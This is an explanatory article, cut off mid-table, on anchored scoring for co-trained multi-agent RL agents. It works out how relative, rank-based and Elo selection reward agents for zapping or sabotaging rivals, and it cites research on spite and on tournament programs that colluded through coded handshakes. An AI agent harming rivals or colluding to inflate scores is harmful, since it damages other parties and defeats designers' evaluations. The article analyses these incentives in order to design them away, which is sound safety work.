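# Scoring co-trained AI agents against a fixed reference population

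## What anchored scoring is and the problem it addresses

Anchored scoring is a way to rate AI agents that learn together in one training run. Each agent plays matches with a fixed set of other agents, called the reference population. Its anchored score is its average return, which is the total points it collects in a match, averaged over those matches. The reference agents are frozen, meaning their parameters (the numbers that learning adjusts) no longer change, though they may still react to what others do within a match.

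Many training schemes rate agents by how they do against each other. An agent can then raise its rating by playing better or by making the others do worse. Anchored scoring is meant to keep some of the benefits of competition without rewarding agents for weakening each other.

### How agents learn together

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several such agents in one environment, each trying to increase its own total reward. The setting can be cooperative, competitive or mixed, depending on how far the agents' rewards align (Liu, Lever et al., 2019, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*). Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so what counts as good play changes whenever they learn.

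Self-play is the simplest way to supply opponents. An agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of roughly its own strength. Self-play combined with deep neural networks produced superhuman Go and poker agents. In a constant-sum game such as Go, the players' returns always add up to the same total, so hurting the opponent is the same as winning. The two differ only in games where all players could do well at once.

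Population-based training trains many agents together and occasionally replaces a weak agent with a randomly altered copy of a stronger one. Liu and colleagues trained 32 agents this way on simulated two-against-two soccer, drawing four at random for each match. An agent could be replaced when its expected win rate against another chosen agent fell below 0.47. Agents that learn in the same run and compete in this way for reward or survival are called co-trained agents, or rivals.

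### The two places where a score acts

A scheme like the soccer one uses two scores. The learning reward guides updates to an individual agent's parameters during training, and the selection score determines which agents the scheme copies, keeps or drops. Liu and colleagues gave each soccer player a learning reward with several weighted parts, including simple bonuses meant to help it explore, but they calculated the selection score, a rating, from match results alone.

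The learning reward and selection interact. In the soccer experiment, selection also tuned the weights inside the learning reward, and over the run the agents' rewards shifted from short-term bonuses towards the result of the game. So if a designer removes a harmful incentive from the learning reward, selection may put it back. Some schemes have no learning reward. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, evolved a population of written prompts for a language model whose parameters never changed, so selection was the only optimization pressure.

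### One zap under four scores

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, gather apples in an orchard. Each apple is worth 1 point, and there are enough apples that no agent's picking reduces another's. Each agent can also "zap" another, which takes 1 point from the zapper and 10 from the victim. If nobody zaps, everyone ends the match with 50 points. If A zaps B once, A ends with 49, B with 40, and C and D with 50 each. The zap lowers the group's total by 11 points, and A gains nothing from it.

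Whether training encourages the zap depends on how agents are scored. An absolute score is the agent's own return, and A's has gone down by 1. A relative score falls when rivals do better, such as a rank or the difference from the rivals' average. That average was 50 and is now 46⅔, so A's difference has gone from zero to plus 2⅓. A also benefits if training drops the lowest-ranked agent. When all four were tied at 50, that rule would have had to pick one at random, but now B is alone at the bottom and A is safe.

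The words "live" and "anchored" describe something else, namely the company in which an agent earns its return. An agent's live score is its average return in matches with its current co-trained rivals. Chong and colleagues write both kinds of score in nearly the same form. Let *m(i, j)* be the result that agent *i* can expect against agent *j*. Then

live score of *i* = average of *m(i, j)* over opponents *j* drawn from the current population

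anchored score of *i* = average of *m(i, b)* over the members *b* of a frozen panel

An agent's live score contains only its own return, but a selection rule compares live scores, and A's zap has lowered B's to 40. Choosing survivors by live score is therefore relative in effect, even though each score is absolute. With anchored scores, A plays in an orchard with three frozen agents, and B plays its own matches elsewhere. If A zaps one of the frozen agents, A ends with 49, B still has 50, and the victim's loss doesn't affect any ranking.

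| Score | A, if nobody zaps | A, after zapping once | B, after A's zap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live (own return with current rivals) | 50 | 49 | 40 |
| Relative (difference from rivals' average) | 0 | +2⅓ | −9⅔ |
| Anchored (own return with frozen agents) | 50 | 49 | 50 |

Freezing the opponents is not enough by itself, because a designer could still score A by its margin over them, and the zap would then raise A's score again. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to a direct comparison. Two factions of three language-model agents gathered resources for building projects on a grid and could also attack and steal. The Blue faction followed a fixed set of written rules. A search procedure rewrote the Red faction's rules over 30 generations, starting from adversarial ones.

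When the search counted only Red's own productivity, survival and avoidance of fights within the faction, Red started building. Its score rose from 0.483 to 0.602 by the seventh generation, and the correlation between the two factions' scores was close to zero (+0.088). The researchers then changed the target to Red's score minus Blue's. Red never overtook Blue and trailed by 0.27 on average. In a variant where lone attacks nearly always failed, it trailed by 0.66, which suggests that attacks had helped narrow the gap. The evidence is thin, because the runs with the margin target used two random seeds per evaluation and the search changed rules rather than parameters, but it supports the same conclusion as the orchard arithmetic.

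### Why designers use relative scores

Relative scores are attractive mainly because they need no outside standard. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* (1994), Reynolds bred steering programs to play the children's game and rated each by the share of time it avoided being "it" over 24 games against six random members of the population. He didn't need to write an expert player first. The programs also couldn't overfit to a single expert's quirks, which would mean learning to beat that expert without becoming good at tag in general.

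The task also gets harder as the agents improve. Nolfi and Floreano explain in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998) that if the task is to catch one very efficient prey, almost every randomly generated predator scores zero, which leaves no differences to select on. Prey that start out clumsy and improve along with the predators avoid this problem. The same problem can appear late in training. Chong and colleagues write that "the loop has nothing left to climb" once agents satisfy a fixed test.

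But such a score is a poor measure of progress. In the tag experiment, 50% meant "about as good as the population average", however good that average was. Two populations can both improve quickly while their scores stay the same, which Nolfi and Floreano call the Red Queen effect, a term from biology.

### The worry about harm

A training scheme that rewards zapping will probably produce agents that zap. Some researchers fear that the agents could also come to harm others even when it earns them nothing. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". An agent that zaps only to raise its score is not spiteful in this sense, because it would stop if zapping no longer raised its score. Macé and colleagues concentrate on spite because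 they expect an agent's preferences to outlast other features of its behaviour, and because two spiteful systems would find a destructive conflict less bad and a settlement less attractive.

They describe several ways spite could arise. Selection can favour it directly. If the agent with the highest fitness survives, an agent can improve its chance of coming top by lowering the others' fitness, so a preference for harming them becomes a "direct proxy" for success. Spite might also arise because it makes an agent's threats believable, because the agent imitates vengeful humans, or because learned behaviour generalises badly. Changing the scoring mainly affects direct selection for spite.

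Biologists have used the word in a slightly different way. Spite in the sense of the biologist W. D. Hamilton is a willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more, which describes the zap exactly and makes no claim about motives. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) sets out a model by Morgan and Steglitz (2003) of when such behaviour spreads. In the standard model of evolution in games, the replicator dynamic, a strategy grows when its own payoff beats the population's average, and spite dies out. Morgan and Steglitz let selection act on local comparisons. If *x_i* is the share of the population that uses strategy *i*, and *g_ij* is the payoff to *i* when it meets *j*, then

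d*x_i*/d*t* = *x_i* Σ_j (*g_ij* − *g_ji*) *x_j*

so a strategy grows by earning more than whoever it meets. Replacing *g_ij* − *g_ji* with *g_ij* − β*g_ji*, where β runs from 0 to 1, gives intermediate degrees of spite. A strategy of zapping every partner once would die out at β = 0 and take over at β = 1.

The theory is clearer than the evidence on AI systems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that selection on relative performance leads to aggression and spite. But they say that questions such as whether agents rewarded that way are more prone to conflict "remain largely unanswered".

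In 2023, Macé and colleagues proposed selecting candidate models on absolute rather than relative performance when the models interact with one another. They list this among possible changes to training, without a formula or experiment, so the details still need to be worked out. Their example of the problem already defines fitness as direct performance on a task, which is an absolute measure. An agent can still benefit from harming the others, because the agents share an environment and the best one wins. For the proposal to work, an agent's actions must not affect the scores it is compared against. Anchored scoring is one way to arrange that, and splitting the rivals into separate pools is another.

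### Where frozen opponents came from

Researchers used frozen opponents long before this worry arose, and for other reasons. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) is an early example that in effect used an anchored selection score. It studies a repeated game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting always scores higher in a single round. Axelrod had run a tournament with 62 entries and found that a strategy's results against eight of them accounted for 98% of the variance in tournament scores. He then evolved populations of twenty strategies, scoring each one only by its games with those eight.

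In a second experiment, each strategy played the nineteen others in its own population. Cooperation collapsed at first, then recovered after ten or twenty generations as strategies that returned cooperation spread. Using eight fixed opponents also had a drawback, because strategies could learn to exploit one of them. In 11 of 40 runs, the typical evolved strategy did substantially better than the tournament's winner this way, and Axelrod doubted that such strategies would do well elsewhere.

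In the 1990s, researchers in competitive coevolution, who evolved populations against each other, began to measure progress by testing individuals against past opponents. Cliff and Miller tested the best individual of each generation against the best of its opponents' ancestors. Floreano and Nolfi's "master tournament" added the champions of later generations. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, call improvement against earlier opponents historical progress and improvement against both earlier and later ones global progress. Counting victories can still mislead. Stanley and Miikkulainen, in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011), point out that a strategy that defeats 499 of 500 champions ranks above one that defeats 498, even if it loses when the two meet.

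Rosin and Belew used the archive in training. Their "Hall of Fame" keeps the best individual of every generation as a test for later ones. When Nolfi and Floreano drew each robot's ten opponents from all past generations instead of the latest ten, predators and prey improved steadily. Before that change, they had kept abandoning and rediscovering the same few strategies. But once the prey also had a camera, ordinary coevolution made progress without the Hall of Fame, and its robots tended to beat those trained with it, though results varied a good deal between runs. Nolfi and Floreano had warned that a growing archive weakens the pressure to cope with current opponents.

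A Hall of Fame grows during the run, while a reference population stays outside the competition. Chong and colleagues use a panel of that kind, frozen at the start, but only to measure progress; the live score still determines which prompts survive. Under anchored scoring, the score against the panel determines survival instead. Whether this change is worthwhile depends on whether it removes the gain from harming rivals, including indirect harm, and whether opponents that never improve provide enough competitive signal for the agents to keep learning.

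## Calculating what a training scheme pays for harming a rival

The gain from harm is the change in an agent's score when it lowers a rival's return, including any return the agent gives up to do so. A designer can calculate it before training by writing down the scoring formula, working out how one harmful act changes each return in it, and subtracting the score before the act from the score after. If the result is positive, the scheme rewards the act.

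### Scores relative to the average

Suppose *N* agents train together, and each agent's score is its own return minus the average return of the other *N* − 1 agents:

score of *i* = (return of *i*) − (sum of the other agents' returns)/(*N* − 1)

Now agent *i* pays *c* points to take *h* points from one rival. Its own return falls by *c*. The rivals' total falls by *h*, so their average falls by *h*/(*N* − 1), and the agent's score rises by the same amount because the scheme subtracts that average. Together,

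gain from harm = −*c* + *h*/(*N* − 1)

This is positive whenever *N* is less than 1 + *h*/*c*. A zap in the orchard takes 1 point from the zapper and 10 from the victim, so the training scheme rewards it in any population of fewer than 11 agents.

| Agents (*N*) | Fall in the rivals' average | Gain from one zap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | +9 |
| 4 | 3.33 | +2.33 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.26 | −0.74 |

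Some schemes subtract the average of all *N* agents, including the one they are scoring. That multiplies every gain by (*N* − 1)/*N*, which doesn't change its sign.

The formula also applies to habitual zapping. If every agent plays one two-player match against each of the others, and one agent zaps every opponent, that agent's average return falls by 1. Each rival suffers one zap in its *N* − 1 matches, so its average return falls by 10/(*N* − 1), and the gain is the same as before.

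A large population gives less protection against harm that reaches many rivals at once. If the act takes *h* points from each of *k* rivals, the gain is −*c* + *kh*/(*N* − 1). When it hits all of them, *N* cancels out and the gain is *h* − *c*. Refusing to help can have this effect. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, discuss a game in which each player may put one unit into a pot, which the game multiplies and splits equally among everyone. With four players and a multiplier of 6, a player who keeps its unit saves 1 but loses 1.5 from its share, a net loss of 0.5. Each of the others also loses 1.5, so the player's gain in relative score is −0.5 + 1.5 = +1. The gain is +1 for any number of players and any multiplier. Chalub and Souza therefore expect evolution to favour non-contributors even where contributing would raise a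 player's own payoff.

The cost *c* is a net figure, so it can be negative. If zapping B lets A pick apples that B would have taken, A's own return may rise, and then even an absolute score rewards the zap. Hammond and colleagues list both competition for a limited resource and relative selection as ways that harmful dispositions could spread. Changing how agents are compared does not remove this kind of gain.

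### Ranks and cut-offs

Many schemes keep the best few agents and drop the rest. Suppose four agents return 20, 19, 12 and 8, and the top two survive, so the third would be dropped. If the third agent zaps the second, the returns become 20, 9, 11 and 8, and the attacker survives in its victim's place.

| Agent | Nobody zaps | Third zaps second | Fourth zaps second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 20 | 20 |
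| Second | 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Third | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Survivors | First, second | First, third | First, third |

Under this rule, the point the attacker used doesn't matter, because 11 is still higher than 9 and 8, so the attacker gains the whole value of surviving. In the last column, the fourth agent attacks and loses the point, but the third agent gets the place. *Sabotage in Contests* (2015), Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey of the economics literature, describes sabotage aimed at one rival as a public good for everyone else in the contest. They credit Konrad with the argument that larger contests should therefore see less sabotage, because working harder helps a contestant against every opponent, while sabotage helps it against only one.

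But the argument is about the average contestant. Put the same two agents in a population of 40 from which the best 20 survive, with the twentieth returning 19 and the twenty-first returning 12. One zap still swaps them, provided that the point the attacker loses doesn't drop it behind the twenty-second. Only one agent in 40 can win a place this way, compared with one in four before, so the incentive is rarer, but it is just as strong for the agent that has it. In a real run, ranks are uncertain, so every agent near the cutoff has some incentive to attack, in proportion to the chance that one more zap would decide whether it survives.

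The evidence on contest size is thin. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite an earlier experiment by Harbring and Irlenbusch that found no effect, but sabotage there hit all opponents at once, and *N* cancels out in that case. The effect of closeness has more support. The survey cites work by Brown and Chowdhury on British horse races, where making the better horses carry more weight made races more even and increased interference between jockeys. It also cites a finding by Corral and colleagues that referees in Spanish football sent off fewer players when one team was well ahead.

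The position of the cut-off also affects who gets attacked. When only one contestant wins, the strongest is the natural target. When everyone except the last contestant wins, Yumoto's analysis in the same survey predicts attacks on the weakest, because each contestant needs only one other to finish below it. A training scheme that drops its lowest-ranked agent each round has this second structure.

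### The theory of spite in finite populations

The same arithmetic appears in evolutionary game theory. John Maynard Smith called a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population plays it, a rare newcomer with a different strategy (a mutant) cannot spread. His criteria assume an infinite population. Schaffer (1988) extended the idea to finite populations in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*. Neill (2004) explains in *Evolutionary stability for large populations* that the finite case differs because a mutant never plays against itself. If it hurts whoever it meets, all the damage falls on its competitors.

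In Schaffer's version, a strategy is stable if no lone mutant can earn more than the average of all the other players. Ireland (2006), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, gives an equivalent description in which the players behave as if they were at a Nash equilibrium of an artificial game. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Each player's payoff in the artificial game is its real payoff minus the average of the others'. These differences add up to zero, so the artificial game is zero-sum even if everyone can do well in the real one. A designer who scores agents by their difference from the average makes them play the artificial game.

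Ireland also considers a population that splits into separate matches. Four players in two pairs all earn 2. A mutant in the first pair then changes its behaviour and ends up with −1, leaving its partner with −10. The mutant has lost 3 and its partner 12, so the formula gives −3 + 12/3 = +1. The mutant spreads because its −1 beats the others' average of −2, even though both players in the other pair still earn 2. Ireland suggests letting others copy a mutant only if its own payoff is not negative. This would stop the mutant in the example, but not one that ends with 1 while pushing its partner to −10. Similarly, a minimum return in a training scheme would block attacks that push the attacker's own return below the minimum, but not attacks that reduce it less.

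The standard illustration is the hawk–dove game, in which two animals meet over a prize. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares with another Dove. Two Hawks injure each other. Neill quotes Schaffer's result that stable populations play Hawk more often when they are finite, and that they do so more as the population gets smaller. In an example by Chalub and Souza, the prize is worth 3 and the harm from a fight is 10. A single Hawk is more likely than chance to take over a population of Doves if the population is small, but less likely than chance above 13 animals. Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Evolutionary determinants of war*, apply Schaffer's concept to small groups of countries and find that stable preferences lead countries to reject a larger number of peaceful divisions of resources than they would under Nash play.

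The effect usually fades as the population grows, but Neill shows that it can persist. In one of his games, a mutant earns 2 against the common strategy, the same as the common strategy earns against itself, while the mutant's opponent earns 0. Here *c* is 0 and *h* is 2, so the gain is 2/(*N* − 1), which is positive in every finite population. The mutants increase until there are three, when their losses against each other cancel the advantage. Three mutants are a tiny share of a large population, but they persist, and Neill gives an example in which a second kind of mutant then arrives and the two kinds take over together.

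All of these models compare a player with the whole population, but Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, compare it only with whoever it meets. The gain from harm is then *h* − *c*, or +9 for the zap, however large the population is. With a weight of β on the rival's payoff, the gain is β*h* − *c*, which is positive for the zap once β exceeds 0.1. They simulated 1,000 players in a hawk–dove game with a prize of 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6. The number of Hawks settled at 667 when β was 0 and 815 when it was 0.1, and the Doves died out when it was 0.2.

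A designer applying the formula should set *N* to the number of agents in a single comparison. A scheme that trains thousands of agents but compares them two at a time has the same incentives as a population of two.

### Elo ratings as a selection score

Elo ratings, originally a measure of chess players' strength, are an example of such a scheme in actual use. Liu and colleagues used them as the selection score for their 32 soccer agents. After a match between agents *i* and *j* with ratings *R_i* and *R_j*, the scheme first calculates the result it expected:

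*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*R_j* − *R_i*)/400))

It then adds *K*(*s* − *E*) to *i*'s rating and subtracts the same amount from *j*'s. The score *s* is 1 if *i* won, ½ if it drew and 0 if it lost, and *K* sets how far one match can move a rating. Neither the winner's margin nor the number of points either side collected affects the update.

Suppose a designer used this score for orchard matches between two equally rated agents, each of which may zap once. If neither zaps, they draw 50–50 and their ratings don't change. If only A zaps, it wins 49–40, so its rating rises by *K*/2 and B's falls by *K*/2. If both zap, they draw 39–39. Each agent is better off zapping whatever the other does, so selection pushes both towards a draw in which each scores 11 points less and their ratings stay the same. These rating changes don't depend on population size. With 32 agents and a score relative to the average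 of the others, the same zap would change A's score by −1 + 10/31, or −0.68, and selection would discourage it.

Selection of this kind responds to habits, though, so a single zap would hardly affect it. Because match results were very noisy, Liu and colleagues set *K* at only 0.1, and a win between equals moved each rating by 0.05. The threshold for replacement, an expected win rate of 0.47, corresponds to a rating gap of about 21 points. Starting from equal ratings, it would take more than 200 straight wins to open a gap that wide.

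The soccer experiment doesn't show that Elo encourages harm. One team's win is the other's loss, so stopping the opponent is part of playing well. Liu and colleagues also turned off physical contact between players, which made fouls impossible. The problem arises when a designer applies a rating made for such games to a game in which both sides could do well, because the rating treats every match as having a winner and a loser.

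### How well the models fit training runs

The evolutionary models assume that success in the game determines who reproduces and that offspring inherit the parent's strategy. Selection in population-based training comes close to meeting these assumptions, because when the scheme copies an agent, the copy inherits any habit of harming opponents.

Unlike the animals in these models, the agents also learn between selection events. If the learning reward is an agent's own return, each zap lowers that return by a point, so learning discourages the zapping that selection favours. Learning also has plenty of time to act, because Liu and colleagues required an agent to have 2 billion frames of experience before it could first be replaced and 400 million more before each later replacement. The formula gives the direction of selection, but not whether selection or learning will have the stronger effect.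 With a relative learning reward, both would favour harm.

The models also typically assume a single mutant in an otherwise uniform population and treat payoffs as exact averages. In a training run, every agent differs from the others, all of them change at once, and luck decides many matches, so a small gain from harming a rival may be too small to distinguish from noise.

A victim that zaps back also reduces the attacker's net gain, and Chowdhury and Gürtler report laboratory experiments in which the threat of retaliation deterred sabotage. But retaliation requires knowing who the attacker was. The soccer environment did not tell agents whom they were playing, so they had to infer it from behaviour. Hiding identities makes it harder for a victim to retaliate later, and also harder for an attacker to pick out the rival just above it in the ranking.

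### Evidence from people

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, tested the effect of relative rewards on 336 students. In each group, one student played an employer and three played workers for 30 rounds. The employer chose the total wage bill and the wage spread, the difference between the winner's wage and each loser's wage. Each worker then chose an amount of effort, *e*, which raised their own output, and an amount of sabotage, *s*, which lowered the output of both other workers. Effort cost *e*²/70 and sabotage cost *s*²/20. Each output also included a random number between −60 and +60, and the worker with the highest output won.

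In equilibrium, each extra unit of sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by 1/120, so it is worth Δ/120 when the wage spread is Δ. At sabotage level *s*, the extra unit costs *s*/10. A worker who cares only about money should stop where the gain equals the cost, at *s* = Δ/12. This predicts sabotage of 4, 8, 12 and 16 for the four spreads on offer (48, 96, 144 and 192), and none when wages are equal.

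In the basic version of the experiment, sabotage averaged 11.0 when wages depended on rank and 5.7 when they were equal. It rose with the wage spread, but only about half as steeply as predicted (0.041 per unit of spread instead of 0.083). Rank-based wages also raised effort from 24.9 to 37.9. Most of the extra effort went into making up for sabotage, each unit of which reduced two people's output, so average output rose only from 13.6 to 16.0.

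Employers seem to have noticed the sabotage, since they chose rank-based wages 59% of the time in the basic version but about 85% of the time in a version where sabotage was impossible. Because employers set the wages, the comparison between wage schemes is not randomised. Sabotage could not earn a worker anything under equal wages, so the 5.7 recorded there evidently had other causes. A designer who removes the gain from harm should therefore not expect the harm to fall to zero.

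Two changes that did not alter the payoffs also reduced sabotage. Average sabotage across all wage schemes was 9.5 in the basic version, where the instructions used neutral labels. It was 7.1 when the instructions referred to employers, employees and "sabotage", and 4.4 when the four participants could send each other messages. These effects depend on how people respond to words and agreements, so they may not carry over to agents in training.

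### Evidence from game-playing programs

In 2004 researchers re-ran Axelrod's tournament for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and allowed several entries from one team. The University of Southampton (2004) announced that its team had won with programs that could recognise each other and collude. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007) explain the method in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*. Each program opened with a coded sequence of moves. Ordinary members that recognised their leader cooperated while it defected, which gave the leader the highest possible score. They always defected against outsiders. The leader finished 13% ahead of the best competitor outside the team.

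Rogers and colleagues also measured the effect in a test tournament with 18 outside programs. Against outsiders, the leader used tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. With four helpers, the leader averaged 2.57 points per round, while an outside program that simply played tit-for-tat averaged 2.10. With a single helper, the outsider averaged 2.21. The team therefore raised its leader's score by more than it lowered everyone else's. They also tried formats that other researchers had proposed as a defence, in which the tournament repeats and one program drops out each time. When the program with the lowest running total dropped out, a team of three or more won every time, because its members outlasted the outsiders and became a growing share of the field. Dropping the lowest scorer of the latest tournament was a better defence. A team of five then won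 55% of the time, against 96% in the ordinary format, though Rogers and colleagues attributed the difference to chance playing a larger part.

People designed those programs by hand. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, come closer to an experiment on training. They evolved three strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma to do well in a Moran process, which models a population of fixed size. At each step, a copy of one member replaces another chosen at random, and members with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied. This continues until one strategy takes over. Half of each training population played the candidate strategy and half played another strategy from a fixed list of 150. The candidate's score was its chance of taking over. That chance rises when the opponent earns less, so the score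 was relative even though the opponents never changed.

Two of the three evolved a "handshake", an opening sequence of moves that identifies copies of themselves. They cooperated with programs that completed it and defected against nearly all others. The third, which evolved in a smaller population where moves sometimes went wrong, cooperated with any strategy that didn't defect too often. Knight and colleagues found that other strategies, which had evolved to maximise their average total score, could cooperate with many opponents and were the best at invading other populations. *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes strategies that were trained to perform well against more than 170 fixed opponents and won standard tournaments.

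This contrast fits the theory, but it is a weak test because Knight and colleagues did not train matched strategies that differed only in the score. Defecting also earns more in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so defection may have evolved because of the points it earns rather than the harm it does to the opponent. Their results on population size are stronger evidence. Among 164 strategies, always defecting ranked second at taking over a population of two, where only relative payoff matters, but it was not in the top sixteen in populations of three or seven.

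### The missing experiment on trained agents

A brief search found no experiment that trains the same learning agents under both relative and absolute selection and compares how spiteful they become. Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison between two scoring targets, but their optimization search changed written rules without changing the models' parameters.

Studies of language models under competition do not fill this gap. In the simulations in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9–14% of actions when agents faced moderate pressure to survive. There were none when every agent survived and the agents competed to reproduce instead. This suggests that the kind of competition affects how often agents attack, but the models were not trained during the simulations, so the result reflects what they had already learned. *neuralFOMO* (2025) describes a more direct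 test of envy, in which each of eight language models divides points between itself and a peer, then chooses again after being told whether it is ahead or behind. Running this test before and after relative selection would show whether selection had changed the models' choices, but the study tested only existing models.

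## Calculating a score against a fixed population

The most fully developed method for scoring agents against a fixed population comes from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games made at DeepMind. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced Melting Pot in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* to test whether agents trained together can also deal with unfamiliar agents.

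### Melting Pot's formula

Every Melting Pot game takes place in a substrate, which is the map, the objects on it and the rules. A scenario combines a substrate with a background population, a set of agents that the researchers trained beforehand and then froze. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the substrate without limit, but they first encounter the background agents in the test.

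A scenario also specifies which players are focal. For a game with *N* players, it does this with a list of ones and zeros, *c* = (*c*₁, …, *c_N*), where *c_i* is 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if it is a background player. In an eight-player game with six focal players, *c* could be (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). The number of ones is *m*, here 6. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. For each focal place, draw an agent at random from the focal population. For each background place, draw one from the background population.
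2. Play the match and record each player's return, *R_i*.
3. Add up the focal players' returns and divide by *m*.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

In one line,

focal per-capita return = (1/*m*) Σ_i *c_i* E[*R_i*]

where the sum runs over all *N* players and E stands for the average over the random draws and over chance events in the game. The zeros in *c* remove the background players' returns. Those players affect the score only through what they do to the focal players, much as the map does.

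Because each draw is independent, the same agent can fill several places. Suppose some agents in a population have learned to clean a river and others to pick the apples that grow when the river is clean. A match may then contain six pickers and no cleaner. The formula is designed to penalise this kind of specialisation.

Melting Pot has three kinds of scenario. In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, which tests whether the group keeps cooperating when a few unfamiliar players join. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, and the focal players have to fit in. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets et al., 2022) describes a berry-growing game in which plants ripen faster when more of them are the same colour. Four focal players who prefer red berries join twelve background players who plant green ones, and they do best by accepting green. In universalization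 mode, copies of a single focal agent fill every place, so there are no background players. In a game about chemical reactions, one learning algorithm did well in other scenarios but badly in universalization mode, because its agents had learned roles that depended on others playing different roles.

These modes differ in how far they anchor a score. With one focal player among background players, *m* is 1 and the formula gives the anchored score from the orchard example. In resident mode, most of the players a focal agent meets are other focal agents, so much of its return still depends on its rivals. A universalization score isn't anchored at all.

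### Putting different games on one scale

A point may be easy to earn in one game and hard in another, so averaging raw returns would let the games with large numbers dominate. Melting Pot rescales each scenario's result:

normalized score = (return − worst return)/(best return − worst return)

The organisers of the 2023 Melting Pot contest, described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), normalized scores using the worst and best returns from the baseline agents in *Melting Pot 2.0*. According to the contest page on AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, they averaged the normalized scores over the scenarios in each substrate, and then over the four substrates. *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later analysis of the results, explains that a score above 1 means a team's agents did better than the best baseline, and a score below 0 means they did worse than the worst.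 Eight of the 23 teams in the final evaluation scored above 1.

Poorly chosen bounds can make scores misleading. Partway through the contest, the organisers announced in AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update* that they had been using the wrong ones. They had taken the upper bound from "exploiters", agents trained directly on a test scenario, and the lower bound from an agent that acts at random. These are usually the best and worst agents, but in several scenarios the exploiter did no better than the random agent. In a game called Coins, Agapiou and colleagues found that the random agent did so badly that every other agent seemed to do well, although none had learned to cooperate. If the bounds were −100 and 10, for example, an agent that earned nothing would score 0.91.

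In training, the bounds also determine how much each scenario matters. One extra point raises the normalized score by 0.1 if the best and worst baselines are 10 points apart, but by only 0.01 if they are 100 points apart. Agents will therefore learn mostly from scenarios with narrow bounds. The bounds should come from agents outside the comparison. If the best co-trained agent set the upper bound, its rivals could raise their normalized scores by lowering that agent's return.

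A later contest for language-model agents used each scenario's theoretical minimum and maximum, which don't depend on any agent. But it then compared the contestants by Elo rating (*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, 2025), so each contestant's final score again depended on the others.

### Turning a test into a training objective

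Melting Pot forbids training in its test scenarios. Leibo and colleagues say of a scenario that "we do not allow agents to train in it", and Agapiou and colleagues permit any training method that doesn't use the test set. The exploiters do train in the test scenarios, but they are used only for comparison. Using the formula as a training objective is therefore an adaptation of Melting Pot's method, and the published results don't show how agents trained that way would behave.

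Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, made such an adaptation for cooperative games, including a cooking game from Melting Pot. They first trained background agents that differed in how much they valued other players' rewards and how strongly they avoided losses. They then trained a focal agent to increase the focal per-capita return in scenarios that mixed copies of it with these background agents. Finally, they tested the focal agent with a second background population that was absent from its training.

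A designer who scores agents against a fixed population needs separate reference agents for training and testing. Otherwise a high score may only mean that an agent has learned its opponents' quirks, as happened with Axelrod's eight fixed opponents. The separation can also weaken over time if designers keep changing their agents in response to test scores, which is to some degree training on the test. The 2023 contest gave teams 22 public scenarios to use as they liked and ranked them on 51 hidden ones. For ten days before the final evaluation, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 and adjust their agents, though they never saw the scenarios themselves.

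The designer must also decide who receives credit for a result. Melting Pot gives one score to a whole population because it is meant to rate the training method that produced it. But a training scheme has to reward or select individual agents. Villin and colleagues could avoid this question because their focal players were all copies of one agent. When the focal players are rivals, the way the designer assigns credit determines whether they learn to attack each other.

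### Individual and pooled credit

In an example match in the orchard, six of the eight players are focal. Without any zapping, the focal players' returns are 10, 12, 8, 14, 6 and 10, with a mean of 10. Then the first player zaps the second. As before, the attacker loses 1 point and the victim loses 10. But this time the zap also clears some ground, where the attacker picks apples worth 3 points, so the attacker gains 2 points overall.

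| | Attacker | Victim | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth | Focal mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No zap | 10 | 12 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| One zap | 12 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 8.67 |

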